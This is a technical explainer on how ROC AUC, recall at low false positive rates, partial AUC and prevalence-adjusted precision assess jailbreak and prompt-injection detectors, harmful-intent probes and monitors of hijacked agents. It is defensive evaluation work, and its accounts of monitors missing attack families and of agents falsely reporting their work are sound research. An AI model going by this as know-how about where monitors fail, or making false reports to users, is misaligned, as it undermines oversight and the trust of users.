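Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card* (2025) reports both ROC AUC and recall at a low false positive rate for three small classifiers that detect prompt injections and jailbreaks (prompts that try to override a model's safety training). The table below adds two calculated columns, the lowest recall possible at each ROC AUC and the recall that a simple model of the scores predicts.

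| Classifier | ROC AUC | Lowest possible recall at 1% FPR | Predicted recall at 1% FPR | Measured recall at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 0.987 | 0% | 79% | 21.2% |
| Version 2, 86M parameters | 0.998 | 80% | 96% | 97.5% |
| Version 2, 22M parameters | 0.995 | 50% | 91% | 88.7% |

The predictions assume that benign and harmful scores follow two bell curves (normal distributions) of equal width. The benign scores have a mean of 0 and the harmful scores a mean of d, both with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between a random harmful score and a random benign one then has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √2, so

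ROC AUC = Φ(d / √2),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. An FPR of 1% requires a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the benign mean, so

recall at 1% FPR = Φ(d − 2.33).

For version 1, a ROC AUC of 0.987 gives d = 3.15, and the predicted recall is Φ(0.82), or 79%. Both metrics depend only on the order of the scores, so this calculation works even if the raw scores don't look like bell curves, as long as some order-preserving change to them would produce two such curves.

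Both version 2 models come within three percentage points of the prediction, while version 1 falls 58 points short. At the threshold that gives a 1% FPR, version 1 missed 78.8% of the attacks, so every benign prompt in the top 1% scored higher than at least 78.8% of the attacks. Pairing those benign prompts with the missed attacks accounts for 0.0079 of the 0.013 by which the ROC AUC falls short of 1, or about 60% of all the wrongly ordered pairs. Under the bell curves, the top 1% of benign prompts would account for only about a quarter of the wrongly ordered pairs. Removing those prompts would raise version 1's ROC AUC to about 0.995. Version 1 therefore ranked nearly all the benign prompts well but gave a few of them some of its highest scores.

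*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's earlier paper on the first version, said that this version "generalizes well to new distributions". Its ROC AUC of 0.987 on unfamiliar data is consistent with that claim, but at a 1% FPR it would have missed almost four in five attacks.

Meta attributes the jump in recall to a new training objective, which penalizes some benign prompts to reduce false positives on unfamiliar data. The results are consistent with this explanation, but version 2 also had more training data and dropped a separate label for injections that Meta had found too broad. The model card does not separate the effects of these changes. The benchmark is private, and Meta does not report its number of benign prompts, which determines how precisely recall at 1% FPR can be measured.

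The size of the gap also depends on the test. Meta ran the same classifiers on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool-using agents face prompt injections, and compared them at the point where each reduced the agent's usefulness by 3%. Version 1 prevented 67.6% of the attacks and the larger version 2 model prevented 81.2%, a gap of 14 points instead of 76.

### When the order stays the same but the gaps widen

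If two classifiers both have bell-shaped score distributions of equal width, the one with the higher ROC AUC also has the higher recall at every FPR. But when ROC AUC is close to 1, a tiny difference in it corresponds to a much larger difference in recall at a low FPR.

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) compared several kinds of probe on 12 small language models, training each probe on 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts. Probes that used the difference between the two classes' average activations had a mean ROC AUC of 0.975 and a mean recall of 70.6% at 1% FPR. Probes that adjusted this difference to rank the harmful prompt above the benign one in more pairs had means of 0.982 and 79.7%.

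A difference of 0.007 in ROC AUC thus came with a nine-point difference in recall. The bell curves predict recalls of about 67% and 74%, seven points apart, so most of the difference follows from the general shape of ROC curves and is not evidence of a special weakness in the simpler probe. By contrast, ShieldGemma, a 9-billion-parameter safety classifier that Llorente-Saguer tested on the same prompts, had a ROC AUC of 0.94 but a recall of only 30%, compared with a predicted 45%.

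Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, provide evidence that ROC AUC can be a good guide to recall. They trained probes to predict whether Llama Guard 3 would label a model's response unsafe. A standard probe takes a model's activations as input. An "anchored" probe takes the distances between those activations and the activations for a fixed set of reference prompts, so it can be trained on one model and used on another. The table gives the results on two sets of prompts.

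| Probe | BeaverTails: ROC AUC | BeaverTails: recall at 10% FPR | Toxic-chat: ROC AUC | Toxic-chat: recall at 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, same model | 0.965 | 86.0% | 0.886 | 68.6% |
| Anchored, same model | 0.949 | 82.0% | 0.875 | 65.9% |
| Anchored, best probe chosen from other models | 0.864 | 63.5% | 0.836 | 53.0% |
| Anchored, average over probes from other models | 0.811 | 55.4% | 0.816 | 47.7% |

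On both sets, the four probes rank in the same order by recall as by ROC AUC, but the gaps in recall are wider. On BeaverTails, going from an anchored probe trained on the same model to the best one from another model lowers ROC AUC by 8.5 points and recall by 18.5 points. The bell curves predict an even larger drop in recall, from 85% to 61%.

However, the strip below an FPR of 10% is ten times as wide as the strip below 1%, so it has more influence on ROC AUC. The BeaverTails figures are also imprecise, because each test split had 200 responses, of which only about 2% to 12% were unsafe, depending on the model. On a different task, predicting the correct answers to TruthfulQA questions, Bakker and Louizos also found that choosing the best probe from other models raised ROC AUC slightly, from 0.725 to 0.731, but lowered recall from 37.4% to 34.0%.

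### When nearly all of an attack family falls below the threshold

The ranking of two detectors can reverse at a lower FPR. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) used twelve families of jailbreaks to test detectors that read a model's internal signals. They set each threshold using benign prompts from real users, aiming for an FPR of 1% or 5%.

On Llama-3-8B, the MTK detector had a mean ROC AUC of 0.962 over the twelve families, while a linear probe had 0.938. With the 5% FPR target, MTK detected 74.2% of the attacks on average and the probe 68.3%. With the 1% target, MTK detected 17.4% and the probe 41.6%. The actual FPRs on new benign prompts were 0.6% for MTK and 0.4% for the probe, so the probe did not detect more attacks by flagging more benign prompts.

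ROC AUC and detection diverge even more for single families. On Llama-2, MTK had a ROC AUC of 0.942 for one family but detected only 11.4% of it at an actual FPR of 5.4%, where the bell curves predict about 73%. When a lower threshold raised the FPR to 7.6%, MTK detected the whole family.

This is close to the extreme case at the start of the section. If a classifier catches no attacks until the FPR reaches x and all of them after that, its ROC AUC is 1 − x. A jump at an FPR of 5.8% would give an AUC of exactly 0.942. Nearly all the attacks in the family score within a narrow band just below the highest-scoring 5% of benign prompts, so a small change in the threshold can take MTK from catching almost none of them to catching almost all.

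The 500 prompts in this family are variations on a single request, which may partly explain why their scores are so similar. Detection was also low when the requests varied. Tehabsim and colleagues built a set of 850 different requests in the same style, and MTK detected only 11.2% of them on Llama-2.

A narrow band of scores also makes detection sensitive to details of the detector's setup. MTK scores each prompt by comparing it with a bank of 1,600 reference prompts, half benign and half malicious. On Mistral-7B, Tehabsim and colleagues redrew the bank at random while keeping the test prompts and the rest of the detector fixed, and detection of the same attack family ranged from 0 to 100%. The range was the same in 50 runs that also varied the test sample and other random choices. The median detection rate in those runs was 30.3%, whereas the default setup had detected every attack in the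 family. The ROC AUC averaged over all the families changed relatively little across the runs.

The reference bank may not be the largest source of this instability. Tehabsim and colleagues caution that the differences between banks did not consistently exceed the uncertainty from sampling the test prompts. Whatever the source, a single figure of 100% or 0% for this family would have been misleading, and the average ROC AUC showed little sign of the instability.

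In 11 of the 16 combinations of detector and language model, the detector caught fewer than 20% of the attacks in at least one sizeable family at the 5% target, despite a ROC AUC of 0.85 or more for that family. In other cases, ROC AUC was low too. Another detector, HiddenDetect, caught none of the same attack family on Llama-3, and its ROC AUC for that family was 0.09, far worse than chance.

### When a task produces many scores

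For AI agents, the FPR itself needs a unit. An agent may take dozens of steps in one task, and a monitor that scores every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the relation for n independent steps with an FPR of p each:

FPR per task = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the FPR is 5% per step and false alarms are independent, a harmless ten-step task has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Keeping the rate for the whole task at 5% would require an FPR of about 0.5% per step, which restricts the threshold to an even narrower strip of the ROC plot. False alarms in the same task often occur together, so the real rate is lower than this calculation gives, but it cannot be lower than the rate for a single step.

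In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested probes for deception in agents that carry out everyday tasks with email, shopping and other apps. One probe was meant to detect false claims in the agent's reports to the user. Of 332 complete runs by Gemini models, 37 contained such claims. The probe's ROC AUC was 0.979, but with the threshold set for an FPR of 1%, it detected only 7 of the 37 deceptive runs (18.9%). It detected 21 (56.8%) at an FPR of 2% and all 37 at 5%.

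Bell curves with the same ROC AUC predict about 71%, 79% and 89%, so the probe does much worse than predicted at 1% FPR and better at 5%. The comparison is rough because Zhang and colleagues measured detection per run but FPR per neutral turn, and runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. At the threshold that catches every deceptive run, the share of honest runs with a false alarm could therefore be well above 5%.

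In an experiment on AgentDojo, Gao tested a monitor that read a small model's activations after the model had received an injected instruction and predicted whether the model would carry it out. Each test case consisted of ten attempts at the same task. The ROC AUC over individual attempts was 0.922. Gao then set a threshold so that at least one safe attempt would trigger an alarm in about 5% of cases. At this threshold, the monitor detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt.

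Part of the contrast arises because the ROC AUC describes single attempts, while the alarm rate describes groups of up to ten. Gao also considers the result insufficiently supported because it rests on fewer than the 40 unsafe cases the plan required. But this difference in units cannot explain every shortfall. On a benchmark of high-stakes prompts with one score per prompt, another of Gao's monitors had a ROC AUC of 0.957 but detected only 64.2% of the positive prompts at a threshold set for a 5% FPR, compared with the 78% expected from the bell curves.

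### Partial AUC

One remedy is the partial AUC, which is the area under the ROC curve from an FPR of 0 up to a chosen low limit. In the ten-item ranking from earlier (H H B H B B H B B B), a limit of 1/3 covers the two highest-scoring benign items. Recall is 0.50 at the first and 0.75 at the second, and each benign item adds 1/6 to the FPR, so the partial AUC is (0.50 + 0.75) / 6 = 0.208.

The raw value is hard to interpret because its maximum is x, not 1. Dividing it by x gives 0.625, the average recall over the chosen range. This is also the probability that a random harmful item scores above a random benign item from the highest-scoring third of benign items. *A novel estimator for the two-way partial AUC* similarly defines partial AUC as a probability involving only benign items within a limited range of scores.

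McClish, a medical statistician, proposed a different rescaling in 1989. scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.roc_auc_score* returns it when the user sets a maximum FPR. If A is the raw partial AUC, the rescaled value is

½ × [1 + (A − x²/2) / (x − x²/2)].

Random scores give A = x²/2 on average, which maps to 0.5, and a perfect ranking maps to 1. The ten-item ranking gets 0.775, compared with a full ROC AUC of 0.833.

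The rescaled value has the same interpretation as the full AUC only for chance and for a perfect ranking. The values between them are not probabilities of ranking a pair correctly, although *omicsNPC*, a paper on gene and protein data that uses this formula, says the interpretation is the same throughout. With an FPR limit of 1%, version 1 of Prompt Guard would get at most 0.60, which looks barely better than chance if read as a full AUC. Yet it caught 21.2% of the attacks at that FPR, where random scores would catch 1%.

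*Threshold-free Evaluation of Medical Tests for Classification and Prediction* (2013) calls partial AUC "somewhat unsatisfying" because the limit on the false positive rate is subjective and has to be fixed in advance. This objection is weaker when an operator already knows how many false alarms reviewers can handle. But when two ROC curves cross, changing the limit can change which classifier has the higher partial AUC.

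A narrow range also discards data. With 500 benign prompts and an FPR limit of 1%, only the five highest-scoring benign prompts directly affect the partial AUC. *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* warns that comparisons of partial AUCs may have too little statistical power to detect a real difference. Raising the limit to 10% includes more benign prompts, but it also brings back the original problem on a smaller scale, because nine tenths of the weight then falls on FPRs above 1%.

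### Recall at one rate, or a logarithmic scale

Recall at a fixed FPR is easier to understand than partial AUC, and it describes a decision an operator could make. However, it gives no information about neighbouring thresholds. In the MTK results on Llama-2, for example, recall at 5.4% FPR does not show that the detector would catch everything at 7.6% FPR. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes recall at a single FPR as often too sensitive to noise, and instead measures the area under the ROC curve with FPR on a logarithmic scale, from 0.1% to 10%. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) does the same for very strong classifiers, using a definition from Anthropic that rescales the area to run from 0 to 1.

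On a logarithmic scale, the range from 0.1% to 1% is as wide as the range from 1% to 10%, so each has half the weight in the average. The earlier classifier, which catches nothing below an FPR of 1% and everything above it, has a full ROC AUC of 0.99 and an average recall of 0.90 up to an FPR of 10%. Its average recall on the logarithmic scale is 0.50, and its partial AUC up to 1% is 0.

The logarithmic version still depends on a chosen range, and its value is no longer the probability of ranking a random pair correctly. A score of 0.50 is well above chance, since random scores would get only about 0.02. Half of the result comes from FPRs that small test sets can hardly measure, because with 1,000 benign prompts, an FPR of 0.1% corresponds to a single misclassified prompt.

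## How does the share of harmful examples change each number?

Half of the items in a safety test set may be harmful, compared with perhaps one in a thousand in real traffic. For the same classifier at the same threshold, moving from the test set to real traffic does not change recall, false positive rate (FPR) or ROC AUC, and it hardly changes accuracy, but it can cut precision from 0.98 to below 0.05.

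### Precision and accuracy at any prevalence

If a classifier with a recall of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.02 screens 100,000 items, of which 100 are harmful, it flags 95 of the harmful items and 1,998 of the 99,900 benign ones. Only 95 of the 2,093 flagged items are harmful, so precision is 0.045.

The same reasoning works for any prevalence. Harmful items that the classifier flags make up prevalence × recall of all items, and benign items that it flags make up (1 − prevalence) × FPR. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

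precision = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × FPR)

In *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020), Brabec, Komárek and colleagues derive this formula from Bayes' theorem. They recommend plotting precision against prevalence so that readers can look up the precision for their own traffic.

Accuracy adds the harmful items that the classifier flags to the benign items that it allows:

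accuracy = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − FPR)

The table applies both formulas to the classifier above. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and 1 − FPR.

| Prevalence | Precision | Accuracy | F1 | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy of flagging nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.979 | 0.965 | 0.964 | 0.965 | 0.500 |
| 5% | 0.714 | 0.979 | 0.815 | 0.965 | 0.950 |
| 0.1% | 0.045 | 0.980 | 0.087 | 0.965 | 0.999 |

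As harmful items become rarer, accuracy rises while precision falls. Accuracy is an average of recall (0.95) and 1 − FPR (0.98), weighted by the shares of harmful and benign items, so it moves toward 0.98. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a filter that flags nothing is more accurate than this classifier. A classifier is more accurate than such a filter only if it flags more harmful items than benign ones, which means a precision above 0.5. This classifier reaches that precision only at a prevalence of at least 2.1%.

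F1 falls because precision falls while recall stays the same. Macro-F1 falls less, from 0.965 to 0.538, because it averages the F1 scores of the harmful and benign classes, and the benign class's F1 is still 0.99 at a prevalence of 0.1%.

The ratio of harmful to benign items among those flagged equals their ratio in the traffic multiplied by recall / FPR, which is 47.5 for this classifier. At a prevalence of 0.1%, there are 999 benign items for every harmful one in the traffic and 21 for every harmful one among the flagged items, so precision is 0.045. Raising recall to 1 would increase precision only to 0.048, while reducing the FPR from 2% to 0.1% would increase it to 0.49.

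Prevalence can also change which of two classifiers looks better. Suppose a second classifier has a recall of 0.70 but an FPR of 0.001. At a prevalence of 50%, the first has the higher F1, 0.964 against 0.823. At 5% their F1 scores are almost equal, at 0.815 and 0.814, and at 0.1% the second scores much higher, 0.519 against 0.087. Brabec and colleagues warn that researchers could exploit this by picking a prevalence at which their own method scores best.

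### Why ROC AUC stays fixed and AP moves

Recall depends only on the harmful items and FPR only on the benign ones. Deleting a random half of the harmful items therefore leaves recall, FPR and ROC AUC unchanged, apart from sampling noise.

The ten-item ranking from earlier (H H B H B B H B B B) shows how ROC AUC and AP respond differently to prevalence. If we replace each benign item with ten that have almost the same score, prevalence drops from 40% to 6.25%. The number of harmful-benign pairs rises from 24 to 240, and the number in the right order rises from 20 to 200, so ROC AUC is still 0.833. But precision at the four harmful items goes from 1, 1, 3/4 and 4/7 to 1, 1, 3/13 and 4/34, so AP falls from 0.830 to 0.587.

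On a mostly harmful test set, the same effect makes AP look flattering. Consider a weak classifier whose FPR is always the square of its recall. To catch half of the harmful items it must flag a quarter of the benign ones, and to catch 90% it must flag 81%. Its ROC AUC is 2/3. On a large test set with c benign items for every harmful one, its AP is ln(1 + c) / c, which gives these values:

| Prevalence | AP by chance | AP of the weak classifier | ROC AUC |
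|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.900 | 0.948 | 0.667 |
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.667 |
| 5% | 0.050 | 0.158 | 0.667 |
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.047 | 0.667 |

A classifier that few operators would want can thus have an AP of about 0.95. Akinrele and Gowda's word-frequency detector had a similar AP on a mostly adversarial test set, and only its ROC AUC shows that it was much better than this classifier.

Brabec and colleagues also show that the ranking of two classifiers by area under the precision-recall curve can reverse when prevalence drops from 10% to 0.1%, while their ROC AUCs stay the same. This sensitivity to prevalence is one point in the dispute over whether AP or ROC AUC is better for comparing classifiers.

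### Reweighting a test set

A change in prevalence can hide or mimic a change in the classifier. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (Siblini, Fréry and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a fraud detection system whose area under the precision-recall curve fell over time. The share of fraud also fell, so the curve alone could not show whether the detector had got worse.

Their remedy is to calculate precision as if every test set had the same reference prevalence. The calculation multiplies the false positives by a weight w, which is the number of benign items per harmful item at the target prevalence divided by the number in the test set:

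precision at target = TP / (TP + w × FP)

For example, suppose a test set has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign items, and the classifier from the first table flags 950 of the harmful items and 20 of the benign. For a target prevalence of 0.1%, w is 999. Precision is 950 / (950 + 19,980), or 0.045, the same as in the table. Using the reweighted precision at every threshold gives the AP for the target prevalence.

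Without such a correction, many published precision figures are too high. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (Brabec and Machlica, 2018) points out that researchers often keep all the examples of a rare class and discard much of the common one. The classifier then produces fewer false positives on the test set than it would in real use.

An evaluator could instead reach the target prevalence by discarding items at random, which on average gives the same values as the formula. Siblini and colleagues tested their formula on a set of credit card transactions, 0.17% of which were fraudulent, and got nearly the same values as the average of 1,000 random subsamples.

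A single subsample can be far off, though. Brabec and colleagues tested an image classifier on finding agamas, a kind of lizard, which made up 0.1% of the test images. They estimated its performance at a prevalence of 1% both by reweighting the full set and by discarding random non-agama images until 5,000 images remained. Over 30 repetitions, the precision-recall curves from the smaller sets varied considerably, even though 5,000 images would be plenty for many balanced tests. They therefore advise keeping every test item and reweighting.

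Reweighting adds no information about the FPR. In the example above, each of the 20 false positives counts as 999, so any error in the measured FPR carries over into the estimated precision.

### Agent failures and AI-generated images

The correction is large in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026), which tested detectors for silent failures, where an agent stops before finishing a task without reporting an error. Failure is the positive class, and 144 of the 165 test runs had failed. At an FPR of 10%, the combined detector had a recall of 0.632 and a precision of 0.978, but flagging every run would already have given a precision of 0.87.

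Naagarajan and Streif then applied the prevalence formula. Precision would be 0.25 if 5% of runs failed and 0.06 if 1% failed. A stricter threshold with an FPR of 5% would lower recall only to 0.576 and raise precision to 0.38 and 0.10, respectively. They conclude that such a monitor should rank runs for human review, not replace it.

Low prevalence can also reverse the choice between two systems. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (Singh, Verma and colleagues, 2026) compared an ensemble of AI-image detectors with its best single member on 2,000 pictures of faces, half of them AI-generated. The table gives the results at a threshold of 0.5, along with F1 and accuracy at a prevalence of 1%, calculated from the measured rates.

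| | Single detector | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.901 | 0.960 |
| FPR | 0.007 | 0.066 |
| Accuracy at 50% | 0.947 | 0.947 |
| F1 at 50% | 0.944 | 0.948 |
| Precision at 50% | 0.992 | 0.936 |
| Precision at 1% | 0.565 | 0.128 |
| F1 at 1% | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Accuracy at 1% | 0.992 | 0.934 |

On the balanced test set, the two systems have the same accuracy and the ensemble has a slightly higher F1. The ensemble also misses fewer AI-generated images, which could be a reason to prefer it. But if only 1% of images were AI-generated, almost nine in ten of its alerts would be false, compared with fewer than half of the single detector's.

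The ensemble and the single detector tied on accuracy only because half the examples were harmful. The ensemble's recall and FPR are both 5.9 percentage points higher, and these differences cancel out only when the classes are equal in size. The single detector already had higher precision and ROC AUC (0.996 against 0.990) on the balanced set, so the ranking did not reverse on every metric.

Both projections assume that the measured recall and FPR would hold in real use, which is doubtful for the images. Singh and colleagues found that all the real faces they checked had one JPEG compression setting and all the generated faces had another, so software could separate the two classes by that setting alone. On a second set of 80 screenshots, neither system did detectably better than chance.

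### Detectors of hijacked agents

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audits eleven evaluations of detectors that search records of AI agents' actions for prompt-injection hijacks or other anomalies. In test sets with both classes, attacks or anomalies made up 16.5% to 86.3% of the items. None of the evaluations varied that share, and only four reported a threshold-free measure.

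Abbasi and colleagues then ran their own tests on AgentDrift, a synthetic benchmark of agent sessions in email, banking, web, coding and medical settings. Their test pool had 831 hijacked sessions and 825 harmless ones. Of the harmless sessions, 600 were ordinary and 225 were "hard negatives", which the detectors more often mistake for attacks.

They trained several detectors. The behaviour model applies logistic regression to ten features, such as the number of tool calls and the length of the tools' outputs. The combined model adds the number of times the agent used each tool. The sequence model is a small neural network that reads the tool calls in order, and the text model uses the frequencies of words and word pairs in the whole session. For each of these, they set the threshold to flag 80% of the hijacked training sessions.

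They also tested AlignmentCheck, a published prompt that has an LLM check whether each action serves a goal the user did not set. It needs no training, and it flags a session if the LLM finds any such action. The AlignmentCheck results below use Llama 3.3 70B.

| Detector | ROC AUC | Recall | FPR | Precision at 2% prevalence | AP at 10% prevalence | AP at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
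| Behaviour | 0.830 | 0.795 | 0.284 | 0.054 | 0.403 | 0.152 |
| Combined | 0.879 | 0.771 | 0.192 | 0.076 | 0.523 | 0.232 |
| Sequence | 0.936 | 0.682 | 0.045 | 0.238 | 0.699 | 0.382 |
| Text | 0.999 | 0.763 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.984 |
| AlignmentCheck | 0.856 | 0.847 | 0.221 | 0.073 | 0.338 | 0.089 |

The combined model's ROC AUC of 0.879 looks respectable, and its precision is about 0.80 on the test pool, where about half the sessions are hijacked. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, precision would be 0.076. At that rate, an analyst reviewing the alerts from 1,000 sessions would open about 203 sessions to find 15 hijacks, with 12.2 false alerts for every true one. If 0.1% were hijacked, precision would be 0.004.

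Random scores would have an AP of about 0.022 at 2% prevalence, so the combined model's 0.232 is still roughly ten times the chance level. Its AP is also much higher than AlignmentCheck's 0.089, although their ROC AUCs differ by only 0.023. The gap is larger in AP because AP depends more on the top of the ranking.

The text model's near-perfect results overstate how good it is, because AgentDrift's generator used different templates for different kinds of session. For example, the word "2026" appears in 74% of the ordinary harmless training sessions but in under 5% of the hijacked ones. On recorded agent runs from AgentDojo, the same model had a ROC AUC of 0.520, close to chance.

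Abbasi and colleagues calculated precision and AP by reweighting the full test pool. An earlier version of their study instead discarded hijacked sessions to reach the target prevalence, and its confidence interval for the combined model at 2% was 2.46 times as wide. The interval was wider because, with 825 harmless sessions, a prevalence of 2% meant keeping only about 17 of the 831 hijacked ones.

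The study assumes prevalences of 1% to 10% because nobody knows what share of real sessions attackers hijack. The detectors judged sessions after they had finished, so a true alert would help an analyst find a hijack but not prevent it.

### The mix of benign items

The prevalence formulas hold only if the mix of items within each class, harmful and benign, stays the same when the share of harmful items changes. If hard benign items replace easy ones, FPR, precision, accuracy, F1, AP and ROC AUC all change. Only recall at a fixed threshold stays the same, because it is computed from the harmful items alone.

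ROC AUC changes with the mix of benign items because some kinds are harder to rank below harmful items than others. It equals the average of the ROC AUCs for each kind of benign item, weighted by how common each kind is. Suppose a classifier has a ROC AUC of 0.99 against ordinary questions and 0.75 against questions about computer security. If a tenth of the benign items are security questions, the overall ROC AUC is 0.966. If half are, it is 0.87. Neither figure depends on the number of harmful items.

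In the AgentDrift tests, the combined model flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of hard negatives. At a prevalence of 2%, its precision would be 0.117 if all the harmless sessions were ordinary, 0.076 with the benchmark's mixture and 0.039 if all were hard negatives. If all the harmless sessions were ordinary, precision would fall to 0.039 only if prevalence dropped from 2% to about 0.6%. As Abbasi and colleagues argue, a precision figure means little unless the reader knows which negatives were used to calculate it.

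Counting failed attacks as negatives can also change ROC AUC. When Abbasi and colleagues tested the AgentDrift-trained detectors on AgentDojo, they first compared 2,294 successful hijacks with 392 runs that had faced no attack, and the combined model's ROC AUC was 0.473. When they added 4,987 unsuccessful attacks as negatives, it rose to 0.626. The same detector happened to give the unsuccessful attacks lower scores than the attack-free runs, so the new pairs were easier to rank correctly.

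Unfamiliar tools can have a similar effect. Hiding all the tool names in the AgentDrift test sessions reduced the combined model's ROC AUC from 0.879 to 0.787 and raised its FPR from 19.2% to 65.7% at the same threshold. An operator whose agents used new tools would therefore misestimate precision if they relied on the original FPR, even with the right prevalence.

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) found a similar weakness in prompt-injection detectors. One detector had an F1 above 0.98 on test prompts similar to its training data, but it flagged about a third of a set of benign prompts about security topics drawn from public sources.

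Shire and Kim also calculated precision at several prevalences. For one detector, it was 0.893 when 10% of prompts were injections, 0.431 at 1% and 0.070 at 0.1%. These figures imply a recall about 75 times the FPR. If the FPR were one third, recall could be at most three times the FPR, and precision at 1% prevalence could not exceed 0.03. Real traffic would rarely consist entirely of such prompts, and Shire and Kim describe the set as a stress test rather than an estimate of the FPR in deployment.

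None of the detectors the researchers trained had a threshold that gave both an F1 of at least 0.95 and an FPR of 10% or less on the public security prompts. Adding hard benign examples to the training data almost eliminated false alarms on a second set of benign prompts, which the researchers had written to resemble attacks, but many false alarms remained on the public prompts. A low FPR on one set of hard benign prompts therefore does not guarantee a low FPR on another.

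The effect can be just as large for commercial products. *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of systems that supervise LLMs, reports that Lakera Guard detected 95.6% of prompt injections with an FPR of 14.4%. It detected 95.3% of jailbreaks, but with an FPR of 81.9%. If 1% of the traffic were attacks, those rates would give a precision of 0.063 for prompt injections and 0.012 for jailbreaks.

The benign items in the jailbreak test included harmless requests inside the elaborate wording of a jailbreak. Every specialised jailbreak detector in the comparison flagged more than a quarter of these prompts on average, apparently because it reacted to the wording and not to the request. *BELLS-O* labels these prompts as benign, so the flags count as errors, but they would be correct for an operator who wanted to block every jailbreak template, whatever the request inside.

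## Which metric should compare classifiers before a threshold is chosen?

Developers often have to choose between classifiers before anyone has set a threshold, so they compare them by ROC AUC or AP. The usual advice is to prefer AP when harmful items are rare, but two groups of researchers argued in 2024 that rarity does not distort ROC AUC and that the choice should depend on which ranking mistakes matter most.

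ROC AUC and AP can pick different winners only when the two classifiers' ROC curves cross. Davis and Goadrich showed that if one classifier's ROC curve is above the other's everywhere, its precision-recall curve is too. *Inherent Limits on Topology-Based Link Prediction* (2023) uses this dominance result to turn an upper limit on ROC AUC into one on AUPRC.

### The case for average precision

Davis and Goadrich wrote in 2006 that ROC curves can give an "overly optimistic view" of a classifier when one class is much larger than the other. They reasoned that a large change in the number of false positives may barely change the FPR. For instance, with 99,900 benign items, 1,000 extra false alarms raise the FPR by only about one percentage point.

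Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, supported this view with simulations. Two of their classifiers have the same ROC AUC, 0.80, but differ in "early retrieval", the ability to rank harmful items at the very top. In the classifier with good early retrieval, harmful items' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and benign items' scores cluster near 0, so some harmful items outrank almost everything while others score as low as most benign ones. In the classifier with poor early retrieval, benign scores are spread evenly and harmful scores cluster near 1, so nearly all harmful items score high, but many benign items do too.

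At an FPR of 1%, the first classifier catches 32% of the harmful items and the second catches 4%. Their ROC curves cross at an FPR of about 28%, and beyond that point the second catches more. The AP values in this table follow from the score distributions:

| Prevalence | ROC AUC of both | AP, good early retrieval | AP, poor early retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.836 | 0.744 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.528 | 0.250 |
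| 1% | 0.80 | 0.256 | 0.030 |

Saito and Rehmsmeier also consider the threshold at which the second classifier catches 500 of 1,000 harmful items. It raises 160 false alarms when there are 1,000 benign items, for a precision of 0.76, and 1,600 when there are 10,000, for a precision of 0.24. The ROC plot is the same in both cases, so in their view it fails to show poor performance.

They also found that ROC AUC and AUPRC ranked real classifiers differently. On a set of 13,555 candidate genes, of which 111 were genuine, RNAmicro had the highest ROC AUC of five gene-finding programs, 0.886, and an AUPRC of 0.054. MiRFinder had a lower ROC AUC, 0.772, but a higher AUPRC, 0.106.

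Papers now routinely recommend AUPRC for imbalanced data. *VAE-Inf* (2026), for example, calls it more informative when data are highly imbalanced, citing Saito and Rehmsmeier. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024), McDermott, Zhang and colleagues searched over 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made such a claim. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only papers that did not make the claim. The most common citation was Davis and Goadrich, who compared the curves, not the areas under them.

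### Does rarity inflate ROC AUC?

Richardson and colleagues tested the claim of inflation by simulating three classifiers. Benign scores followed a bell curve centred on 0, and harmful scores followed one of the same width centred on 0.5, 1 or 1.5, depending on the classifier. Each test set had 10,000 items, with harmful and benign items in a ratio of 1:99, 1:9 or 1:1, and each simulation was repeated 1,000 times. The median ROC AUC of each classifier stayed constant across the three ratios, at about 0.64, 0.76 and 0.86 as calculated from the bell-curve formula, while AP changed sharply with the ratio.

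They conclude that rarity does not inflate ROC AUC. Precision falls when harmful items become rarer because the traffic has changed, and anyone who knows the prevalence can calculate the new precision from the ROC curve. The guidance in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) likewise holds that AUPRC tends to be lower than ROC AUC under imbalance because the two measure different things, not because ROC AUC overestimates performance.

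This answers Saito and Rehmsmeier's point about precision falling from 0.76 to 0.24, but not their point about early retrieval. The classifier that catches 32% of harmful items at a 1% FPR is better for most filters than the one that catches 4%, and ROC AUC does not distinguish them. The difference also appears on a balanced test set, where the AP values are 0.836 and 0.744, so rarity doesn't cause it. Rarity does make it more important, because operators need a low FPR when harm is rare. Richardson and colleagues recommend partial AUC for comparing classifiers at low FPRs. Up to an FPR of 10%, the average recall of the two classifiers is 0.45 and 0.18 at any prevalence.

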